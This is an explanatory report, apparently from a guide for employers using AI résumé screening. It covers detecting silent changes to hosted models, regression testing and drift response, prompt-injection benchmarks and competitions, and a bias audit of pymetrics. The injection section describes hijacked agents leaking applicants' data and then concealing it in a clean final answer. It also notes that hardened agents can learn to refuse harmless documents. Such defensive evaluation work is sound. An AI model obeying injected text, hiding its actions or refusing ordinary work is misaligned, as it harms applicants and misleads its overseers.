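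They then monitored several companies that hosted the same open model, Kimi-K2. In November 2025 the service run by its developer, Moonshot, stayed stable, while nearly every check of another host, DeepInfra, detected a change. In December the system flagged a third host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed. This is one confirmed case, reported by the system's own makers, but it shows that an outside test can detect a change even when the model's name stays the same.

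### Tracking log probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper way to detect changes in a hosted model. Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token it might produce. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called *log probabilities*, along with the answer. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token back and record the log probabilities. Even an unchanged model returns slightly different values each time, because the provider processes each request together with other customers' requests and on different machines, so they compare averages over many requests.

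Suppose three possible tokens have average log probabilities of −0.12, −2.50 and −4.00 at release, and −0.16, −2.10 and −4.60 a month later. The absolute differences are 0.04, 0.40 and 0.60, and their average, 0.35, is the test statistic. A permutation test then shows whether ordinary fluctuation could explain it. An input unrelated to hiring, such as the letter "x", can still reveal a change, because retraining or compressing a model usually alters nearly all its internal numbers and so affects its response to almost any input.

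In the laboratory, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models, with changes both large and tiny. They scored each method by its *AUC*, the chance that it gives a higher change score to an altered model than to an unaltered one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Log probability tracking averaged 0.915 and could often detect a single step of extra training. Repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions came close, at 0.878. At GPT-4.1's prices, however, sending one round of requests an hour would cost $332 a year for the algebra questions and $0.14 for log probability tracking, which sends the letter "x".

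Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 live *endpoints*, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, over more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. Nobody could confirm how many were real. Two providers did not reply to questions about earlier suspected changes, and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. The threshold for reporting a change was very strict, so the method may have missed small ones.

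The rate varied widely between providers. Endpoints at Fireworks changed about twice a year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation. By the rule of three, that record is still compatible with each endpoint changing about once every two years. An employer can reasonably prefer a provider with a good record, but it should still check for changes.

### B3IT and nearly tied answers

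Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method that needs only the text of the answer. It relies on *border inputs*, prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely.

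A model gives every token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If only two tokens matter and the first token's score is higher by d, its probability at temperature T is 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)). At a low enough temperature, the model almost always picks the higher-scoring token, even when d is small. The table shows the effect of a small change to the model that adds 0.01 to d.

| | Probability of the first token at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.001 |
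|---|---|---|
| Exact tie | 50% | 50% |
| Tie after the change | 50.2% | 99.995% |
| Lead of 2 | 88.1% | 100% |
| Lead of 2 after the change | 88.2% | 100% |

At temperature 1, the change is almost invisible in both cases. At the low temperature, it turns an even split into near certainty, but only in the tied case. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, a small change becomes easier to detect on tied inputs and harder to detect on all others.

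Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but computers round numbers, and small fluctuations on a provider's machines can decide a near tie either way. This makes border inputs simple to find. The tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get different answers. B3IT then takes 50 answers to each of five border inputs as its baseline. Each later check takes only three answers per input. Three matching answers to one input are weak evidence of a change, because an evenly tied input would give them a quarter of the time. If every one of the five inputs gets three matching answers, the model has probably changed, since evenly tied inputs would produce this by chance only about once in 1,000 checks.

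B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered versions of nine open models, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best rival that also used only text scored 0.61 at a similar cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Chauvin and colleagues also checked 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these, the switch from Mistral to Ministral. To see how widely the method could work, the team later searched a separate set of 131 endpoints from 34 providers and found at least one border input on 78% of them.

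The employer has to find its border inputs before release, while the approved model is still running. Inputs that are tied for one model are rarely tied for another, so the employer must find new ones after each change. Some services can't be monitored this way because testers can't see the first token the model produces, as happened with two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning.

### Has the model got worse?

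None of these methods measures quality. A shift in one endpoint's log probabilities probably reflected a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens to text, whereas the faults in Anthropic's service in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks. An alarm from a one-letter prompt could indicate either kind of change. Chauvin and colleagues see cheap tracking as a way to decide when to investigate more fully.

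For that investigation the employer needs a *regression suite*, a fixed set of cases with known right answers, which it runs on the old and new versions. *AI Assurance* (2026) points out that monitoring tools would miss a drop in quality if they track only errors and slow responses. The employer cannot expect the provider to do the comparison either. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers publish release notes but rarely disclose which behaviour has got worse.

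An experiment on a task similar to résumé screening shows why updating to a newer model by default is risky. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models to grade from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage was to a search query. They kept the prompts fixed and compared the grades with human ones. With one simple prompt, GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade in 55.8% of cases from 2019, while its successor, GPT-5 Mini, matched it in 35.6%. With a more elaborate prompt that broke the judgement into separate questions, the newer model did better, at 45.1% against 39.0%. The employer would have to test the update with its own prompt to know which result to expect.

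GPT-5 Mini could still judge relevance despite the large drop with the simple prompt. The correlation between its grades and the human ones fell only from 0.61 to 0.56, which suggests that much of the change was in how strictly it graded. Such a shift could seriously affect an employer that shortlists everyone above a fixed score, but might have little effect on one that interviews the top ten candidates. A regression suite should therefore measure the decision the employer actually makes.

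Average scores can also improve while individual decisions get worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate overall than version 3.1, but it got wrong 5.7% of the cases that the older version had graded correctly. Suppose the employer's suite has 400 résumés, and the number on which the assistant agrees with experienced recruiters rises from 320 to 328 after an update. The new version may have corrected 32 decisions and introduced 24 new errors. If 18 of those errors concern applicants with foreign degrees, the employer has a new bias problem that the higher average doesn't show.

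*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single measure, such as the new model's confidence, that worked across tasks to identify the cases likely to go wrong, so testers cannot rely on one to choose which cases to check. *CASPER* (2026) partly addresses this problem for limited budgets by dividing a suite into meaningful groups of cases and first testing the groups that a particular change is most likely to affect. Its evaluation used software repair, so an employer would need to check that it works on job applications.

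*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact suite of important cases and past failures, including tests for bias and leaks of private data. The employer's version could include pairs of résumés that differ only in name, and other résumés that contain hidden commands, because one update can affect all three risks. The framework calls for rerunning the suite whenever the model, the prompt or the underlying documents change. *AI Assurance* adds that a team should test a new model and a new prompt separately before combining them, or it won't know which caused a problem. The suite should also run on a schedule, since lightweight probes can miss a change.

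### Deciding on a response in advance

Once a test shows that the assistant has got worse, the employer must decide how to respond. Sadeghian and colleagues studied three responses: retraining the model, alerting people while the old model keeps running, and rolling back to an earlier version. Their policy allows retraining only if a detector has signalled drift, correct answers are available for at least 70% of the recent cases needed for training, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If the detector has signalled drift but another condition fails, the policy calls for an alert. A retrained model first handles 20% of cases, then all of them, with the old model kept as a backup. The policy calls for a rollback if the new model does clearly worse than the old one, or if the incoming data look corrupt. The check for corrupt data matters because a fault can resemble drift. If the employer's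 software started dropping the second page of every résumé, the right response would be to repair the software rather than adapt the model to incomplete résumés.

This cautious policy did not always match simpler ones, although Sadeghian and colleagues had expected it to do at least as well everywhere. They compared seven policies on 13 sequences of tabular data, none of which involved language models. When the penalty for retraining was no greater than the penalty for one wrong prediction, the best policies retrained on a schedule or at every alarm. Removing the trial stage, and rollback with it, improved the cautious policy on 11 of the 13 sequences, apparently because the trials had rejected many useful new models. Caution helped only when retraining was heavily penalised, and then only on some sequences.

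Every wrong prediction counts equally in these results. An employer may still reasonably keep the trial stage, because a new version that discriminates against one group could do more harm than its error count suggests. Sadeghian and colleagues also warn that responses based only on overall accuracy can hurt particular groups.

An employer with a hosted model usually can't retrain it, but it can revise the prompt, adjust the cut-off score or switch to another model. It can return to the old version only if the provider still offers it. The release plan should therefore name a fallback that the employer has already tested, such as another provider's model or having recruiters read every application again. The plan should also state how large a decline triggers each response, how many recruiter judgements are needed to confirm the decline, what share of applications a trial will use and who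 can stop the system.

Time limits what any plan can achieve. Suppose the employer receives 100 applications a week and recruiters take two weeks to judge them. Collecting 300 judged applications takes five weeks. A trial on 20% of applications takes another five weeks to produce 60 judgements, and a full trial with 100 judgements takes three more. The whole response takes 13 weeks, so if the applicants change every quarter, the employer will finish adapting just as the next change arrives. Sadeghian and colleagues found signs of this in their data. Their policy beat a policy of retraining at every alarm on two of the three sequences with enough time between changes, but it lost on three of the four sequences without enough time and roughly tied on the other.

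The employer can't simply copy their settings, because sending 10% of cases to the new model instead of 20% clearly helped on one sequence and clearly hurt on another. The employer would do better to test the plan on its own past applications, releasing the recruiters' judgements only after the delay they would have in practice, and count how many poor shortlists would go out before anyone acted.

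## Prompt injection experiments: benchmarks, competitions and repeated attacks

Old attacks are a weaker test of security than old applications are of drift, because an attacker who sees one attack fail will write another, whereas the applicants were not trying to defeat the test. Researchers therefore use automated attackers that learn and competitions with cash prizes, as well as fixed sets of attacks. The choice of test greatly affects the measured success rate, which for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.5% on one measure and 63% on another.

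### Scoring usefulness and hijacking together

A security test also has to check that the system still does its job, because an assistant that refuses to read résumés can't be hijacked through them but is no use to an employer who needs them read. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a benchmark that tests both security and usefulness. Its first version had 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. Each security case combines a user's task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as in the body of an email.

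After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated office or bank to see whether the agent sent the email or moved the money. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that this avoids relying on a language model's opinion. The benchmark also gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request to see whether it can do the task at all, because an agent that can't forward an email would otherwise look secure.

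He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, use three rates on AgentDojo. *Benign utility* is the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. *Utility under attack* is the share it completes when there is one, and the attack success rate is the share of attacked tasks in which it does what the attacker wanted. Suppose the employer runs 100 attacked tasks on two versions of its assistant:

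| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Did only the recruiter's task | 80 | 35 |
| Did both tasks | 6 | 1 |
| Did only the attacker's task | 4 | 1 |
| Did neither | 10 | 63 |
| Utility under attack | 86% | 36% |
| Attack success rate | 10% | 2% |

Version B is five times as safe if judged only by attack success rate, but it finishes barely a third of the recruiter's work. The same trade-off appeared when He and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to copy correct behaviour during attacks. Its benign utility fell from 40% to about 16%. The researchers suspect that such training can teach an agent to give up whenever a document contains something that sounds like an instruction, as many harmless documents do.

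### Why a fixed set of attacks ages

The developers of AgentDojo acknowledged in 2024 that their attacks were relatively simple. Model developers have since had time to train against such attacks, and a fixed set of attacks doesn't adapt to new defences. Anthropic reports that its Claude models have reached the top of most public prompt injection benchmarks. It has stopped using one of them, Agent Red Teaming, because the scores no longer distinguished between models. A near-perfect score on an old benchmark shows that a model resists those attacks, but is weak evidence that it would resist new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that most defences with near-zero published attack success rates failed once testers adapted their attacks to them.

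Suppliers may use "adaptive" to mean different things. He and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows how the defence works from one who keeps revising an attack after watching the agent's response. The second kind did much better against agents that the researchers had hardened themselves. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that prewritten attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, while attackers that made around 250 revisions succeeded on up to 10% of 40 difficult tasks. Part of the difference comes from having more tries.

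Some automated attackers adapt only during training. Anthropic tests its coding agents with Shade, a program made by the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged against the newest ones. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for a stronger version of Shade, which had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same 40 scenarios, its success rate against Claude Opus 5 was 90.93%, compared with 2.68% for the older version of Shade.

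Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because the attacker trains on the same scenarios it is tested on, and real attackers rarely know their target so well. But the older Shade had the same advantage, so the jump came from a better attacker. The earlier 2.68% therefore reflected the old attacker's weakness at least as much as the model's strength.

### A competition with 464 attackers

Human attackers can try ideas that no existing program would. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and every model failed repeatedly. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a follow-up competition that focused on indirect injection in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts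 against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The agents used business tools in 18 scenarios, wrote code in 15 and operated a computer screen in 8.

Participants wrote the text for one place that an outsider might control, such as an email or a comment in a code file. They could see the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action they had to make the model take, but the organisers hid the models' names.

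Most scenarios also had a concealment criterion, which required the agent to carry out the harmful action and then give the user a final answer that showed no sign of it. Dziemian and colleagues added this because people tend to read only the final answer, and the full record of an agent's steps is often too long to check. Software verified the action, and a language model scored the answer from 0 to 10, with a pass mark of 7. In the employer's case, a successful attack might make the assistant email out a candidate's telephone number and then give the recruiter an ordinary shortlist.

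Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because an attack also had to be concealed to count as a success. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other criteria in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5%. If an employer mainly fears a leak, the 16% is more relevant, because the data have leaked whether or not the recruiter notices.

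The choice of denominator matters just as much. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all attempts, including drafts that participants never submitted for judging. This gives a success rate of 3.2% over the whole competition, but 12.8% of submitted attacks succeeded. The rate for Opus 4.5 was 0.5%, but attackers beat it at least once in 35% of scenarios (13 of the 37 that count towards the published rates; the other four belonged to a trial round).

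Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers usually know less about their target. The bound doesn't cover attackers who can follow up after seeing the agent's reply. Successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts until the competition ended, so a longer competition would probably have produced more of them.

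### Are more capable models harder to hijack?

Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31. More capable models were slightly harder to hijack, but chance could easily produce a link that weak (p = 0.3). With only 13 models, the data fit a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.3. A strong link is therefore still possible, but the study doesn't show that an employer would get better security by renting a more capable model.

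Capability is a poor guide to how well a model resists attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the more capable models did resist better, with attack success rates of 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

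The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An employer that borrows attacks for its own tests should therefore look for ones that have beaten strong models. It should also run each attack several times, since successful attacks often failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model.

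### Fifteen attempts instead of one

Because an attacker who fails once can send another email, Anthropic's *system card* for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model in July 2026, gives success rates for one attempt and for up to fifteen. The figures come from a later Gray Swan benchmark with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that Gray Swan and its partners chose because they worked against several models. The last column below applies the repeated-attempt formula, which assumes every attempt has the same independent chance of success.

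| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, are comparable because they come from the same attacks. The comparison with Opus 5 is less exact because Anthropic's models ran without additional safeguards, while the other companies' models ran through their public services, which may have had some. Any safeguards would have helped Sol, so they can't explain why Opus 5 did better. But Anthropic chose to publish this comparison, and a benchmark can also be unfair to models that participants targeted while developing the attacks. Anthropic warns that its figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable for that reason.

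Sol's 20.0% is far below the predicted 38%, probably because its weaknesses are concentrated in certain scenarios. In a simplified example, if attacks worked 14% of the time in 22% of scenarios and never in the rest, the average success rate for one attempt would be 3.1%. Fifteen attempts would succeed about 90% of the time in the vulnerable scenarios, or 20% overall.

Another test in the same system card shows how strong this clustering can be. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a computer screen without safeguards. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario. The success rate in that scenario was about 7.5%, which is the relevant figure for an employer whose assistant does similar work.

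Opus 4.5 shows the same effect over more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates from an older Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rate for a hundred would be about 99%. The single-attempt rate is about nine times the model's rate in the competition. One likely reason is that the benchmark used very strong attacks, while the competition counted every failed draft.

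A published rate can also go out of date within weeks. By September 2026 the newer benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and the success rate against Opus 5 within fifteen attempts had risen from 2.0% to 4.8%. The set-up had also changed, with a safety filter now passing some requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that this rerouting did not make two of its other models less robust on the benchmark, so the new attacks more likely explain the increase.

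### What the providers disclose

The employer will often have to rely on figures from the model's provider. VentureBeat compared what four companies had published by the spring of 2026 and found no common measure:

| Company and product | What it published | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Attack success rates in four settings, with and without safeguards | 31.5% of attempts in a browser, without safeguards |
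| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | A score for resisting known attacks through connections to other services | 0.963, where higher is better |
| Google, Gemini 3 | A description of stronger resistance | No figure |
| Meta, safeguards for Llama | Attack success rate on AgentDojo | 17.6% without safeguards, 1.75% with them |

Anthropic's 31.5% is the worst-looking figure, and it comes from a harder test than the others. A company that tests its model harshly and publishes the result can look less safe than one that publishes nothing. Attack success can also vary widely between settings, which a single figure doesn't show. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a coding environment, while 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the model operated a screen.

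OpenAI has since published results for three GPT-5.6 models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks in the company's own tests succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Gray Swan's benchmark ranked the models in the opposite order: attacks succeeded within fifteen attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. An employer would pick Luna based on OpenAI's results but Sol based on Gray Swan's, so its own tests would be a better guide than either.

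For the newest models, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* offers a comparison from outside the providers. It places attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and reports these success rates with 95% margins of error:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
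| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |

The ranking lists GPT-6 Astra but not its successor, GPT-6.2. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 is well within the margins of error, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is a security company and advertises its benchmark as having the highest success rates against leading models, so it has an interest in finding attacks that work. It labels the results "k=5", and a buyer would need to know exactly what that means before comparing them with a rate for one attempt.

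PromptArmor's ranking also differs from Gray Swan's. In September, Anthropic reported that the best rival to its models on Gray Swan's benchmark was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within fifteen attempts, compared with 4.8% for Opus 5. On PromptArmor's test, both Gemini 4 models did better than Opus 5. Google may have improved its models between the two generations, or the two tests' attacks may exploit different weaknesses. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the model's system card has a section on prompt injection, which would be useful for a buyer to read alongside PromptArmor's result.

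### An enterprise benchmark with a 75% failure rate

Models often do much worse in tests that imitate a whole workplace. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, Cohen and Segal (2026) tested eight leading models as company agents in 147 scenarios, including some from human resources. The average model failed in 75% of them, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, failed in 58%. Cohen and Segal published the benchmark for Alice, which sells AI security and offers to help model developers fix the weaknesses it finds, so the company benefits from high failure rates.

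The 75% is far above the competition's 0.5% to 8.5%, but the two tests count different things. Alice ran each scenario three times and counted it as a failure if the model failed even once. This explains only part of the gap, because a model that fails at least once in 75% of scenarios must fail in at least 25% of individual runs.

Differences in the attacks and in the definition of failure probably account for much of the rest. Experts wrote Alice's attacks and checked them beforehand, whereas the competition's rate includes every participant's failed drafts. For an attack to count, the competition also generally required one particular harmful action and a clean final answer. In Alice's test, a jury of eight language models scored each run for security from 0 to 10, and anything below 7 was a failure. In one scenario, an agent failed if it included confidential legal analysis in a summary,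 and seven of the eight models tested did. A jury can penalise subtle mistakes that a simple check of the email log would miss, but it can also be wrong.

The competition's results look much more like Alice's when counted by scenario. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 35% of scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in all of them. However, the competition's participants had thousands of attempts, while Alice used three runs.

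Alice later retested newer versions, and Claude Opus 4.8 did best. The article's text gives its failure rate as 17%, but the results table gives 24%, which fits the 35 failures listed there. Either rate would be a large improvement on the 58% of a few months earlier, but still too high for an assistant that can email applicants' data to strangers.

### What safeguards add

Providers can put further defences around a model. Anthropic uses *probes*, which check incoming material for injected instructions before the model acts on it, and a separate classifier that blocks dangerous actions in the model's output. In a browser test of Claude Fable 5.1 with 110 scenarios and ten attempts at each, 2.64% of attempts succeeded without these safeguards and none with them. By the rule of three, no successes in 110 scenarios is still compatible with attacks succeeding in up to 2.7% of similar scenarios.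 Anthropic had also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show how well the safeguards would work against an attacker trying to get round them.

The stronger version of Shade succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against Opus 5 without probes and 18.21% with them. Even with probes, it succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Safeguards of this kind increase the number of attempts an attacker needs, which gives the employer more time to notice.

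### When a larger set of attacks gives a weaker defence

Developers also use successful attacks to train better defences. A November 2026 study by He and colleagues at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology tested whether more attacks help more. They ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. Against Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith produced 1,783 successful attacks and RL-Hammer produced 1,671.

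They then retrained each model on each set, using two methods. In one, the model copied recorded examples of correct behaviour. In the other, *reinforcement learning*, it tried tasks itself and received a reward for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker. Finally, they tested the retrained models with three kinds of attack that had played no part in the training. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, that the most successful kind of attack broke:

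| Model and training method | Trained on PISmith's larger set | Trained on RL-Hammer's smaller set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 | 11 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 5 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying | 8 | 6 |

The larger set gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but this is weak evidence that size does harm. The two sets for Llama were almost the same size, so those comparisons are of little use in judging the effect of size. For Qwen, the larger set did worse with one training method and slightly better with the other. Even the gap between 19 and 11 is only borderline significant, with a z of about 1.8 if the results are treated as independent samples. Zorz adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them, so the rates don't reflect ordinary use. The experiment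 does show that a tool that finds many more attacks won't necessarily produce a better defence.

He and colleagues think the reason is that an attack tool rewarded for every success can find one trick that works and reuse it with different wording. To test this, they had a language model describe how each attack worked, grouped similar descriptions, and measured on a scale from 0 to 1 how well the groups explained attacks from another source. RL-Hammer's score stopped rising at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's levelled off or fell early on. When the researchers rewarded their own tool for finding new kinds of attack, it reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama.

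The complete method, PIPETTE, combines this tool with a new way of training the defence. On three models, attackers that kept revising their attacks succeeded on between 0% and 10% of the 40 tasks. The retrained Qwen model completed 63 of 97 ordinary tasks, up from 60 before retraining. Because PIPETTE changes both the attacks and the training, these results alone can't show how much of the improvement came from variety.

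Human attackers repeat themselves too. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. These 63 successes amount to a single discovery, so a supplier that says its system withstood thousands of attacks should also say how many different kinds there were. The employer can also ask the supplier's developers to keep one kind out of training and use it only in the final test, to see whether the defence works on attacks it was not trained on.

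### What to ask about a quoted rate

Suppose a recruitment software firm tells the employer that attacks on its model succeed only 0.5% of the time. Three published results for Claude models fit that description, and each looks different with one more figure beside it:

| Where the 0.5% comes from | The figure beside it |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, all attempts in the competition | At least one success in 35% of scenarios |
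| Opus 4.8, one attempt on Gray Swan's benchmark | 5.5% within 15 attempts |
| Opus 4.8 in a browser, with safeguards | 31.5% without safeguards |

The employer should first ask how many attempts the attacker had, and whether the rate counts attempts or scenarios. It should then ask whether the attacker could revise an attack after seeing this model's responses, or only reused attacks that had worked on older models. A rate from prewritten attacks is useful for comparing two versions of a product, but a poor estimate of what a determined attacker could do.

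The employer also has to find out whether it will get the safeguards used in the test. VentureBeat notes that the 0.5% browser figure applies to Anthropic's own products with all their safeguards on, and that customers who connect their software directly to the model don't get those safeguards. A recruitment firm that uses the model this way and adds no defences of its own should not quote that figure to the employer.

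Finally, the employer should ask what a successful attack achieved. Suppose a leak of all its applicants' data would cost $1 million and an undeserved interview would cost $200. An attack with a 0.1% chance of causing the leak has an expected cost of $1,000, while one with a 5% chance of winning an interview has an expected cost of $10. The expected cost of the first attack is a hundred times higher despite its much lower success rate, and an average success rate for the two attacks would hide this.

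VentureBeat advises buyers to run their own tests as well. The employer would run adaptive tests on the complete assistant, with the safeguards on and then off, and count changed rankings and leaked data separately.

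## What has been observed in systems in use

Tests before release are predictions of how a system will behave in use, so the best way to judge a type of test is to look at systems that passed it and then went into use. For bias, one hiring vendor allows an unusually close comparison, because outside auditors checked how it tested its models and another team later obtained its real results.

### A screening test that passed its audit

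The vendor, pymetrics, screened job applicants with short online games that aimed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each job, it trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then scored each applicant from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend", and employers were unlikely to consider those applicants further.

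pymetrics committed to removing bias from every model before release. Its brochure compares an AI audit to the safety tests a new car goes through before anyone drives it (pymetrics, 2023). *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes the company's test. pymetrics ran each model on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 people from its database, with equal numbers from each racial and gender group. The model had to satisfy the four-fifths rule on this group. If it failed, pymetrics trained another version, and if no version passed, the company released none.

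Auditors from Northeastern University examined pymetrics' code in 2020. The company paid for the audit through a grant to the university, in full before it saw the findings. The auditors tried to get a biased model through the company's checks by supplying manipulated data, but failed. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues concluded in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that the company had passed. But the auditors checked only whether pymetrics carried out its chosen test correctly. They had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or to look at combined groups such as Black women, and they did not audit the company's later checks on real applicants.

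### Four million applications

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the recommendations that pymetrics models made on 4,197,168 applications between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications came from 3.4 million people and covered 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The table compares the pooled results with the results for each position, after correction for multiple tests. It includes only positions for which at least 30 applicants had stated their race.

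| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) |

The pooled impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. pymetrics researchers also found no gap that would prompt scrutiny when they pooled their data in an earlier analysis. But 82 positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Chance probably explains no more than a few of these, because the correction limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%.

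These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If all applicants to the affected positions had been recommended at the rate of the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

Pooling can hide such gaps in several ways. Opposite biases in different jobs can cancel out, as the researchers point out in their own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026). A few bad positions can also disappear among many good ones. Pooling can even hide a gap that runs the same way in every job, if the groups apply for different jobs. In this invented example, most Black applicants want the warehouse job, for which the model recommends more people:

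| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 440 of 800 (55%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 0.79 |
| Finance | 70 of 200 (35%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs | 510 of 1,000 (51%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 0.94 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule when assessed separately, but pass when their figures are pooled. Grouping the pymetrics positions into broad occupations still hid most of the problem. The combined ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

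The combined groups that the auditors had left out did worse still. Black women sent 44% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against them. Part of that increase may come from the method, because a group is more likely to fall below four fifths of the best rate when it is compared with more groups.

### Why the test before release missed the gaps

Bommasani and colleagues did not see how pymetrics developed its models, so the cause can't be determined from the hiring records. The most likely cause is that the bias group did not resemble the people who applied. A model may pass equal shares of Black and White players from a general database, but the people who apply for a trading job at a particular bank are not a random sample of that database. If the White applicants play more like the bank's current traders than White players in general do, a gap appears that the test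 could not have shown.

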